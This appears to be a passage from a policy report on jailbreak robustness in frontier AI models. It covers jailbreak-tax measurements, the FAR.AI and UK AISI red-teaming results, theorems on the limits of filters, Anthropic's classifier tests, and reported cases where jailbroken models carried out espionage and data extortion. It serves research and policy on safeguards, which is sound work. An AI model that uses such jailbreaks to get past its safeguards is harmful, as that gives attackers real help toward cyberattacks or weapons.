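### How much ability survives a jailbreak

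A model's dangerous abilities matter less if a jailbreak weakens them. Researchers call this loss of performance the jailbreak tax, and developers could once hope that it would leave an attacker with an incoherent and unreliable assistant.

For *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, researchers at Anthropic measured the tax on five Claude models. Most of their 28 jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. The researchers gave the models five multiple-choice biology tests with and without each jailbreak. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They calculated the loss as

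loss = 1 − (score with the jailbreak ÷ normal score)

Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five models, lost 33.1% on average, while Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% on its highest thinking setting. Most of Opus's loss came from a test on planning DNA cloning, where its score fell from 97% to 73.2%. It lost between 0% and about 6% on each of the other four tests.

The strongest jailbreak was more worrying still, because it let an attacker get past the safeguards while giving up very little performance. It lowered Opus's score by only 2%. When the researchers used it on the three models protected by classifiers, between 92% and 100% of a set of 25 harmful biology requests got through.

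Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, which makes the average less alarming. A jailbroken model's capability matters little if nobody can use that jailbreak on it. The study also covers only one family of models and uses harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. Multiple-choice scores may hide some of the damage to a model's abilities, since a model that can no longer follow the question can still guess.

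Longer tasks gave a different result. When the researchers tested nine jailbreaks on a version of Opus 4.6 doing open-ended biology research, the average loss was 40%. They call this result preliminary, and a skilled attacker would probably adapt the jailbreaks better to such work. But it leaves a gap in the argument, because the best evidence of dangerous ability comes from hacking, where a model works alone for hours, while the best evidence that jailbreaks preserve ability comes from short biology questions. Neither shows how well a jailbroken Astra would attack a network.

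Even a large loss might not protect companies much. Suppose that a jailbreak cut Astra's success rate on a network like Zero Energy from 100% to 60%, and that failed runs cost as much as successful ones. The attacker would then pay about $280 for each network instead of $168. (This ignores the cost of finding the jailbreak and of replacing banned accounts.)

Someone trying to make a biological weapon can't retry so easily, because one bad instruction can waste weeks of laboratory work, and a novice may not know which instruction was bad. The jailbreak tax could therefore still be useful protection in biology, at least against people without training. But relying on it would be unwise when the strongest known jailbreak reduces a model's ability so little.

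Some attackers may hardly need a jailbreak. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from 2025 models despite their safeguards. Developers have since strengthened those safeguards, but the finding shows how little protection a model can have at release.

### When a repair comes too late

Software companies often release products with flaws and fix them later. This is tolerable when most flaws do little harm before they are fixed and victims can recover. Whether it is tolerable for jailbreaks depends on how quickly an attacker can do harm and whether anyone can undo the damage, and pathogens and cyberattacks differ on both points.

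A pathogen takes a long time to make. Hong and colleagues' participants had eight weeks and a stocked laboratory, and more than nine in ten still didn't finish the core tasks. An attacker who needs a model's help throughout such a project could lose that help if the developer fixes the jailbreak partway through. This is why the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case can take a month to respond to a new universal jailbreak.

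The month helps only if the developer learns that the jailbreak exists. Someone who uses it quietly and saves the answers will still have them after the developer fixes it. If the pathogen is contagious and the developer first hears of the misuse from an outbreak, changing a classifier won't help the people who are already ill or those they infect. So for pathogens, the third premise holds for attackers who stay hidden but is weaker for those the developer is likely to notice.

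Cyberattacks are much faster. The quickest Astra run took just over five hours, and no developer can count on finding a new jailbreak, fixing the safeguard and testing the fix in that time. But many victims can recover, as when a company restores its files from backups and replaces stolen passwords, and the developer can at least prevent the next attack. Some harm is still permanent. Nobody can make stolen medical records secret again, and people may die if an attack shuts down a hospital or a power grid.

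People have already misused jailbroken models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had jailbroken Claude and used it to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude carried out most of the operation, and the attackers got into a few of their targets. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying the affected organisations.

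Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. In both cases the bans stopped misuse from those accounts, but some victims had already lost data.

These are a company's accounts of how people misused its own product, and they cover only the misuse it noticed. They show that attackers do get real work out of a model despite its safeguards, but they include no catastrophe. We also can't tell from them how many attacks better safeguards would have prevented, because the attackers might have used another model.

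Biology has no similar record to learn from. The Belfer Center's study of AI-enabled terrorism is a pre-mortem, an analysis of an attack that has not happened. The report that Boko Haram teaches its members to jailbreak models is evidence of interest, which is far from having a working weapon.

The third premise is too strong for most cybercrime. Repairing safeguards quickly and catching criminals may keep the total harm tolerable, as they do with other software. The premise is much more convincing for attacks on critical infrastructure and for pathogens that spread between people, where one success could cause intolerable harm.

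### Whether a requirement gets safeguards built

The fourth premise is that the prospect of delay leads developers to build protection they would otherwise have put off. If it does not, a requirement could delay a model without making it safer.

Anthropic's earlier policy called for stronger safeguards before it could release a model above a capability threshold, and the company says this commitment pushed it to develop its classifiers. Zhang and colleagues note that early trials suggested Claude Opus 4 gave people notable help with acquiring biological weapons, and that this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to the model.

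The policy required classifiers for models under the stricter safety level. Of the five models in the jailbreak study, the three at that level had classifiers, and Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 did not. We would expect this pattern if the policy led the company to add them, but a sensible company with no policy might also have protected its most capable models first.

Gupta and colleagues found that Amazon's model helped people plan radiological attacks. Amazon then trained the model on examples aimed at that weakness and updated its content moderation. It deployed the model more widely only after a second test found no material uplift. That test used the same method as the first, which measures how much help ordinary participants get, so it is weaker evidence about how much help someone skilled at jailbreaks could get.

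Astra's early test results were strong enough that OpenAI couldn't rule out the model reaching the Critical threshold it had set, so the company expanded its testing of how well the safeguards held up.

All three companies followed rules they wrote themselves, so it is hard to tell what the rules achieved. Worry about misuse may lead a company both to adopt a strict policy and to build good safeguards. Anthropic's view of its own policy is useful evidence of how it made decisions, but nobody can observe what it would have done without the policy.

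Weaker incentives than a condition on release must do some good, but they haven't protected every model. Business customers don't want their supplier's model to appear in a story about terrorism, and a public ranking can embarrass a company whose safeguards fail. Lawsuits might also make the company pay for some of the harm. Yet FAR.AI cheaply broke the safeguards of two leading models, although their developers face much the same customers and press as the developers of the two models whose safeguards held.

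Publishing a policy is also not enough. Gupta and colleagues list five large developers whose frameworks tie release to risk thresholds, and note that the companies apply those thresholds very differently. A company that writes its own rule can also weaken it when competitors get ahead. The evidence for the fourth premise is therefore better for specific tests required before release than for general promises to be careful.

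The case for a binding rule is also stronger for harms too large for a developer to pay for. If a criminal uses a model to rob a company, the company can sue the developer, and the prospect of many such claims gives the developer a reason to prevent these crimes. But no developer could pay for the deaths in a pandemic. Liability deters much less once the damages exceed what would bankrupt the developer, and a rule that applies before release doesn't have this problem.

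Developers tend to work towards whatever a release rule tests. If the rule requires only a document, they will get good at writing documents. If it requires that skilled people be paid to try to break the safeguards, and that the model be held back when they succeed, developers have a reason to fix the weaknesses those people find, although they can only use safeguards that somebody knows how to build.

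### The standard that follows

If all four premises hold, they support holding back a dangerous ability until its safeguards are good enough, but not withholding the rest of the model if the developer can reliably separate it from that ability.

The premises concern only help that could lead to a catastrophe, so they don't support requiring that a model have no jailbreaks at all. Requiring that testers find no universal jailbreak after a stated effort fits biology fairly well, but hacking less well, because a narrow jailbreak can be enough there. A standard based on how much a jailbreak costs suits the threat from amateurs with little money, but the people who would gain most from a model may have more training and better funding.

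The argument best supports requiring developers to bring the remaining risk below a set limit before release. Only this standard covers everything in the premises, including what the model can do, how much of that ability remains after a jailbreak, how long an attack takes and how bad it would be. Developers should count a promised fix as protection only if it would arrive before the harm.

This standard is hard to apply because nobody can yet estimate the risk well. In the invented example from the discussion of safety cases, 0.1 biological attacks a year would succeed without any AI model. If Hong and colleagues' range for a typical task applied to the whole attack, the model's effect could be anywhere from preventing 0.026 successful attacks a year to adding 0.162. A limit of 0.05 extra attacks a year falls inside that range, so the developer couldn't tell whether the model met the limit.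 Until the estimates improve, a developer assessing biological risk would have to rely largely on whether skilled testers can find a universal jailbreak, and treat the result as evidence about the risk.

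## Whether complete robustness is possible

If developers could stop jailbreaks completely, a rule could require them to do so, and there would be no reason to set a limit on remaining risk. Developers say they can't, and several groups of theorists have tried to prove that nobody can. The proofs show less than their titles suggest, but they make a perfect safeguard look very unlikely for a model that keeps its dangerous abilities and answers open-ended questions.

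### What developers concede

Anthropic has acknowledged that full robustness to jailbreaks of every kind, including trivial ones, is "probably impossible". In its launch post for Fable 5, it went further and said it is "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks". It aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Anthropic also expects people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, and hopes that it or its partners will find the major ones first.

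OpenAI's plainest concession is about prompt injection, a related attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads while working for somebody else. Fortune (2025) quoted the company as saying that prompt injection, much like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI has also written that spotting a well-made injection is as hard for a filter as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. This isn't quite an admission about jailbreaks, which come from the user rather than a third party, but filters face much the same difficulty with both.

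These companies benefit from saying that complete robustness is unattainable, because others can then demand less of them. A proof would be better evidence than their claims, since its validity doesn't depend on who benefits.

### Behaviour that training makes rare

Refusal training makes harmful answers less likely, but Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, if a model has any probability above zero of behaving badly, some prompt will make it do so. The rarer the behaviour, the longer the prompt may have to be, but the length grows slowly.

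More exactly, they treat the model's output as a mixture of text from a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the badly behaved part before anyone enters a prompt, and it must be above zero. Every sentence has a score for behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The proof makes two further assumptions:

- Whatever the prompt, the average score of the badly behaved part is no higher than some negative number γ.
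- Each sentence typical of the badly behaved part adds, on average, more than β (on a logarithmic scale) to the evidence that the text came from that part.

Then for any ε above zero, however small, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

Because of the logarithm, making bad behaviour much rarer barely lengthens the prompt needed to elicit it. If more training made it a thousand times rarer, log 1/α would rise by 6.9. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at 5 to 20 for Llama models, so the prompt would grow by 0.3 to 1.4 sentences. When they built such prompts for a Llama 2 chat model, about three sentences were enough. They suspect that training on human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out, which would raise β and shorten the prompt.

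The theorem is a problem for anyone who relies on refusal training alone, but it doesn't rule out other protections. If the developer removes the behaviour completely, α is zero and the proof no longer works. The theorem also covers only the model itself, so a classifier might still block the prompt or the answer. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limits on prompt length could help in theory, though a limit short enough to stop a three-sentence prompt would make the model nearly useless.

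The experiments covered attitudes such as agreeableness, which take no expertise, so we can infer little from the results about how well a model prompted this way would do at a difficult technical task.

Proving that a harmful prompt exists is also different from finding it. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) studies models in which every possible output has some input that produces it. Such a model can be jailbroken in principle, but finding the right input may take more computation or information than any attacker has. Wolf and colleagues' proof does include a method for building the prompt, and it worked on the simple behaviours they tested. Experiments are needed to determine whether it would work with reasonable effort against a leading model with classifiers.

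Adding a filter may not remove all the risk either. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) combined filters on a limited computing budget with models whose training makes harmful outputs less likely but not impossible. As they raised the budget, the rate of harmful outputs fell and then levelled off above zero. Both the filters and the grading relied heavily on keywords, so this is weak evidence about the classifiers that large companies use. Dutt and colleagues suggest that eliminating the remaining harmful outputs may take other methods, such as changing what the model can represent.

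### Judging an answer by what it means

If the model produces a harmful answer, an output filter has to recognise it. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can do this reliably by judging what the answer means.

Glukhov and colleagues start from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what computers can decide. If some programs have a certain behavior, such as stealing passwords, and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that behavior. A filter therefore can't be right about every program that a model might write. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and produce outputs of limited length.

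Their own theorem does cover outputs of limited length. It assumes the model can put its answer into any reversible form the user asks for, and that a disguised version of a forbidden answer is also forbidden if the recipient can recover the original. If a filter has access only to the output, with no information about what the user can recover, any harmless-looking answer might be a forbidden one in disguise, so the filter has to allow everything or block everything.

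A filter that also reads the request has more information, and Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result doesn't apply to it. The combined classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built for Anthropic is such a filter. It may still make mistakes, but this theorem doesn't show that it must.

Glukhov and colleagues also point out that a user could ask for several harmless pieces of information in separate conversations and put them together. A filter that checks each answer alone can't prevent this, however accurately it interprets each one. But the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together, so a novice would benefit less than an expert unless the model also supplied the plan.

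Keeping records across conversations also helps here. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. An attacker could still divide the requests among several companies' models. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and user monitoring, so they clearly don't think their results make protection pointless.

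A newer theorem, from *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), states more precisely when a perfect filter can exist. For a model that can produce every finite string of text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. If no algorithm can, any filter that blocks all forbidden outputs must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

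The newer theorem has two acknowledged limits. If a model's outputs have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so a perfect filter for any fixed list of forbidden outputs exists in principle, though perhaps nobody could build it. Glukhov and colleagues' theorem still holds under a length limit, because what it forbids depends on what each recipient can decode. The newer theorem also sets no minimum error rate, so a filter could be wrong about infinitely many answers and still be right about nearly all the answers that anyone receives.

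A monitor can also perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions if it checks every action a program is about to take and can stop each one. For example, a developer could stop an agent from connecting to any computer outside an approved list without having to judge the intent of the agent or its user. This is more useful against hacking than against biological weapons, where the text of the answer may itself be dangerous.

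### Filters that compute less than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some compute-intensive models can't be protected by a filter that uses little enough compute to run on every request.

Ball and colleagues proved that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of prompts that make it produce harmful outputs, such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to set but take a long, predictable amount of computation to solve. The model has time to solve these puzzles but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't decode everything the model can.

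Ball and colleagues prove this only for some models. They designed the model in their proof to fail in this way, and they admit that its behaviour may be "contrived". They reply that an outside body without access to a model's internals needs a filter that works on every model, and a single counterexample shows that no such filter exists. This reasoning is convincing when applied to an auditor who doesn't trust the developer, but less so when applied to a developer, which can inspect and retrain its own model.

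The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), has a more modest title and puts more weight on the gap in computing power between filters and the models they protect. Llama Guard 4, Meta's filter, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. When the researchers tried 1,097 known jailbreak prompts on two smaller filters, 34% got past one and 79% got past the other. These results support their view that weak filters miss a lot, but they are little evidence of how well the much more elaborate safeguards on a model like Fable 5 work.

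The main theorem doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but such a filter could roughly double the cost of each answer. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone who had one would use an untrusted model at all. For jailbreaks, a reasonable answer is that the developer mainly distrusts the user. A second copy of the model that only judges requests doesn't have to follow the user's instructions, although an attacker may find a way to fool both copies. Using the powerful filter only on suspicious requests would save money, but a cheaper filter would then have to decide which requests are suspicious, which brings back the original problem.

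Ball and colleagues' second theorem about output filters holds even when the filter uses more computation than the model. It assumes a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that the theorem needs this assumption because any program that could compute the measure could serve as the filter. The theorem is more relevant to answers whose harm appears only later, such as a business plan that quietly shuts out certain customers, than to instructions for growing a pathogen, which a virologist could recognise on reading.

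All of these filters sit outside the model. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a further limit on such defences. None can remove every failure if it is continuous and preserves the model's usefulness. Continuous means roughly that small changes to a prompt cause only small changes in what the defence passes on. A classifier that passes one prompt and blocks a nearly identical one isn't continuous, so the result may not apply to it.

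Detectors can also read the model's internal activity, as Anthropic's later classifiers partly do. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that outside filters miss much of the useful evidence because they don't have access to that activity. The theorems about outside filters don't rule out a perfect detector of this kind, but Glukhov and colleagues doubt that anyone could guarantee that one would work consistently.

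### Requiring the impossible

It is tempting to turn these results into an argument against any strict rule:

1. No developer can make a model fully robust.
2. A fair rule can't require the impossible.
3. So a fair rule can't make full robustness a condition of release.

The first premise is too broad. A model without knowledge of pathogens can't be made to explain how to grow one. Glukhov and colleagues describe another safe but limited system, which accepts and returns only text from a list the developer approved in advance. It looks impossible, though, for a model to keep its dangerous knowledge, answer open-ended questions from the public and still never give dangerous help.

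The second premise is right about orders, but a robustness requirement is a condition on release. Suppose a town forbids residents to keep a tiger unless the cage can never fail. Nobody can build such a cage, but everyone can obey the law by not keeping a tiger. A developer can likewise comply with a robustness requirement by not releasing the model, so the conclusion doesn't follow. If full robustness is impossible, a rule that demands it is a ban, which may or may not be fair.

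If complete robustness is impossible, one could conclude that developers should never release models with catastrophic abilities, because somebody will eventually get past the safeguards. One could also conclude that developers should meet a lower standard, such as a limit on remaining risk. To choose between these conclusions, we need to know how much harm the remaining failures would do and what people would lose if the model stayed unreleased.

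Amer and colleagues point out that the expected loss from one use of a model is at least the chance that the user is an attacker, times the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden answer, times the smallest loss that such an answer would cause. Suppose people use a model a billion times a year, one in ten million of those uses is an attack, and the safeguards fail against one in a thousand attacks. That makes 100 attacks a year and, on average, one success every ten years. If a success costs $1 million, the expected loss is $100,000 a year, and banning the model would be absurd. If a success starts a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, the expected loss with the same safeguards is $100 billion a year.

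This calculation doesn't include the filter's error rate on ordinary traffic, so a developer can't settle the matter by reporting a low rate. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules state a tolerable error rate for a specified pattern of use and a specified adversary. They also warn against using an impossibility theorem to justify "a prohibition it does not entail". Blocking can do harm too, they point out, such as when a security tool withholds an unfamiliar idea that a defender needed.

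People who want a ban should therefore argue for one openly, based on the harm it would prevent. Demanding full robustness makes a ban look like an engineering target, and companies could waste years trying to meet it.

### Locks, safes and ciphers

Engineers in other fields accepted imperfect protection long ago. Testers rate some safes by how many minutes a skilled person with specified tools would need to break in. Trying every key would eventually break a cipher with a 128-bit key, but a computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A standard based on the effort a jailbreak takes applies the same reasoning to AI safeguards.

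However, the comparison with ciphers makes AI safeguards look better than they are. Adding one bit to a cipher's key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the defender's. With the small models that Gleave tested, a defender could double the computing power an attacker needed only by doubling the amount it used for adversarial training, which was already orders of magnitude larger. Attackers' success also rose steadily as they used more computing power.

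Estimates of how long a jailbreak takes are less reliable than estimates of how hard a good cipher is to break. People have publicly searched for shortcuts in good ciphers for decades, whereas jailbreak estimates come from a limited number of testers working on a model that may be only weeks old. One clever idea could cut the time a jailbreak takes from hours to minutes.

A cipher's job is also simpler, because it keeps out everyone without the key. A public model has to help strangers and work out from their words which ones mean harm. Ciphers don't solve that sort of problem in ordinary computer security either. Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, recalls his long-standing warning that cryptography is "singularly ill-suited" to major network security problems such as viruses, identity theft and break-ins.

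Safes are a better comparison, because a safe only has to hold until a guard arrives. Anthropic similarly aims to make universal jailbreaks slow enough to detect. The developer of a hosted model has an advantage over a safe-maker, since it can close an attacker's account and change the safeguards for everyone at once. But a burglar who has learned to open one safe still has to travel to the next, while a jailbreak posted online may work for everyone who reads it.

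Whether safeguards hold long enough depends on how quickly the developer responds. Seven hours is enough if the developer notices the attempt and closes the account within one hour, but not if it finds out a week later.

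## How hard current models are to jailbreak

Testers measure a model's resistance to jailbreaks in dollars, in hours of expert work, or as the share of attempts that succeed. Nobody has a good way to convert between these measures. FAR.AI's leaderboard, which uses dollars, is the most useful starting point because FAR.AI ran the same attacks on models from four companies.

### The same attacks on four companies' models

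FAR.AI's testers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, which they could combine in more than 100 million ways. A computer picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500, favouring techniques that had worked before (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*).

The testers also assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattack. Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed, and half were simpler but plainly malicious.

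Trying every attack with every request on four models would have taken more than two million tests, so the testers dropped weak attacks early. To stay in the testing, an attack had to succeed on 4 of 8 requests in a domain and then on 12 of 24 new ones. If it then succeeded on at least 54 of all 72 requests (75%), it counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
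|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | – |

Experience made a large difference. On Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and about 2%. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to any one model, so a real attacker who concentrated on Grok or Gemini could probably do better.

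The costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, which took skilled people time to build, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. But some successful attacks needed no original research, and according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, someone could find their components in about fifteen minutes of searching.

Another AI model graded the answers. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 of its grades and found that it had counted 2.3% of failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. The true numbers for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably higher than those in the table.

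The random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, but this result deserves less trust than those in other domains because the grader missed a third of real biology jailbreaks. If it missed them evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't be quite that even, because the testers found ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3.

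Grading errors are less likely to explain the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI. FAR.AI's staff read 200 randomly chosen responses from the two companies' earlier models and, after rechecking disputed cases, found no successful jailbreaks.

The grader looked for detailed, relevant help but didn't check whether it was correct, so some answers counted as successes could have misled an attacker. Correcting for this seems unlikely to eliminate the difference between 385 universal jailbreaks and none.

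### What the zeros mean

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,000 random attacks. The calculation used earlier for clean tests gives 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of the possible combinations would produce a universal jailbreak. Since there are 100 million combinations, as many as about 300,000 could still work, and an attacker would need to find only one of them.

Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak for either model, if one exists. They calculated this differently from the averages in the table. On the same basis as the $14,200, finding a jailbreak for Grok would cost between $102 and $206, depending on the domain, and for Gemini between $307 and $581. (Both figures leave out biology.)

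The $14,200 estimate also depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. If its testers had tried twice as many attacks and all of them had failed, the estimate would have roughly doubled, even though the safeguards would have been no stronger. The estimate is the same for both models and all five domains, so we can't use it to judge which model is safer.

A more serious limitation is that FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to their target. Every attack was fixed in advance, so none could be adjusted after a refusal. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, but say they would have cost too much to run at this scale. The test therefore omitted the attacks that a determined opponent would be most likely to use on Fable 5 or Sol.

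FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the UK AI Security Institute had already developed one in six hours. The Decoder reported that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks that the model carried out over many steps. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the institute's test, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger version. The institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

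Fable 5 also had an advantage in biology, because FAR.AI tested it in July 2026, a month before Anthropic narrowed its broad block on the subject. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the narrower safeguard resists jailbreaks.

### A minimum that doesn't certify safety

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard alongside the results. To meet it, a developer must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that stop any known or easily found version of the listed attacks from reliably getting practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard relies on defences that developers have described publicly and already use in their products, including filters on requests and answers, and monitors on a model's reasoning or internal activity.

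Failing the standard is strong evidence of weak safeguards, because a competitor has already shown how to do better. FAR.AI acknowledges that passing shows only that a model resists common attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's report of a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, days after the leaderboard appeared, supports this.

The standard is therefore a sensible minimum for a release rule, but meeting it is not enough to justify releasing a model that could help cause a catastrophe. A regulator could use it to catch developers who have neglected known defences, but would still need tests by skilled people who can adapt their attacks and have a strong incentive to succeed.

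The ranking may also have changed since July. In August, an index from the security company F5 (2026) also placed Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last, but a more recent table in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* has the newer Grok 4.7 in third place. F5 sells AI security products, and its methods differ from FAR.AI's, so this is only weak evidence that SpaceXAI has caught up. If it has, that would support FAR.AI's view that the weaknesses were fixable.

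### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, has tested leading models' safeguards for longer than most outsiders, usually with the developers' cooperation. It reports how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. These are the main comparisons in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* and in the talk by Davies, both from December 2025:

| What the institute compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
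|---|---|---|
| Biology safeguards of two leading models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Biology safeguards of recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model's safeguards on biology and on other harmful subjects | About 10 minutes (other subjects) | About 5 hours (biology) |

The first row understates the change in one respect. The testers broke the older model with a public technique that anyone who had seen it could have used, but they had to invent a new one for the newer model. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to invent one.

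The last row helps explain why a company can report strong safeguards while people post embarrassing answers from the same model online. Developers have concentrated on a few dangerous subjects, most of all biology. The institute found that even within one category of misuse, some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

Safeguards against hacking misuse seem to have improved since then. The institute needed six hours to break those of GPT-5.5, close to its longest times for biology safeguards a few months earlier. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably in the same test. But this was one model from one of the better-defended companies, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

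A criminal would probably need more time than these figures show. OpenAI says that for the institute's biology tests it provided prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. Criminals don't get this help, and they have to replace accounts that the company bans.

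On the other hand, thousands of people may attack a popular model, and only one of them needs to find a jailbreak. The institute's testers also get better with practice. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has developed more sophisticated attacks. A model that takes the team seven hours to jailbreak after two years' experience may therefore be better defended than one that took it seven hours when it started. Davies calls attack time a rough measure.

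In December 2025, the AI Security Institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and that these got answers nearly as accurate as those from a similar model with no safeguards. The institute has not announced a model that withstood its attacks in the red-team posts on its blog, which run to November 2026.

### Anthropic's tests of its own classifiers

Anthropic has published more detail than most companies about the downsides of its safeguards and how often they fail. Its Constitutional Classifiers check requests and answers against written rules about what content is allowed. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested an early version by offering people up to $15,000 to get answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all ten.

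That version blocked too many harmless requests and was too expensive to use in a product. Anthropic built a more practical one and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The share of ordinary requests that the model refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing power needed to run the model rose by 23.7%.

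Combining the best results from these two tests would be wrong, because the people who failed to find a universal jailbreak were attacking a version of the safeguard that Anthropic considered too strict to release. In February 2025 the company put a practical version online and invited the public to break it. Some 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

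The UK institute and its US counterpart also tested the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Burges Salmon, a law firm, reports that they found universal jailbreaks and that Anthropic changed the system's architecture and filters in response. Serious weaknesses had therefore remained after thousands of hours of earlier attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues' newer system, Constitutional Classifiers++, needed about a fortieth of the computing power of Anthropic's earlier combined classifier and blocked 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Testers made 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

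For the debate about release, the lower cost may matter as much as the robustness. A company has a stronger excuse for leaving out a safeguard if it adds almost a quarter to the computing bill or often blocks paying customers. The figure of one in 2,000 applies only to a narrow set of prohibited subjects, though, and customers who work in those subjects will be blocked by the classifier far more often than the average user.

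The human testers' results don't cover every kind of attack. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced that an automated, adaptive attack had produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, including deployed classifiers.

### Whether smarter models are harder to jailbreak

If models became more robust simply by becoming more capable, a developer could hold a model back and wait for a smarter successor. Davies recalls that when he entered the field, people thought a smart enough model would recognize when somebody was trying to misuse it.

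He says the large gains so far came when companies spent money and effort on particular dangers, by building separate classifiers or training models specifically to resist attack, and that capability hasn't been the main cause of improvement. The institute's comparison supports him, because the ten-minute and five-hour results came from the same model. Its general intelligence therefore can't explain why its safeguards held 30 times longer on biology than on other subjects.

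Davies's other evidence comes from a public competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, in which people attacked many models. The institute compared each model's robustness in the competition with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores tended to be slightly more robust, but differences in score accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

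Even that weak relationship may exaggerate the effect of capability, because the companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safeguards. Comparing exam scores with robustness can't separate the two effects. The comparison could also hide a real benefit of capability if some companies built excellent models but neglected to protect them. A better test would compare models of different capability with identical safeguards. Gleave's experiments on model size came closer to this, but they used only small models and had uneven results.

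FAR.AI's results for two generations of Grok are mixed too. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, and none were for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and the random search found more for Grok 4.5 overall. Improvement in biology alone looks more like the result of deliberate work on biology than of general capability, which we would expect to improve resistance in all five domains. However, SpaceXAI might have made other changes that explain it.

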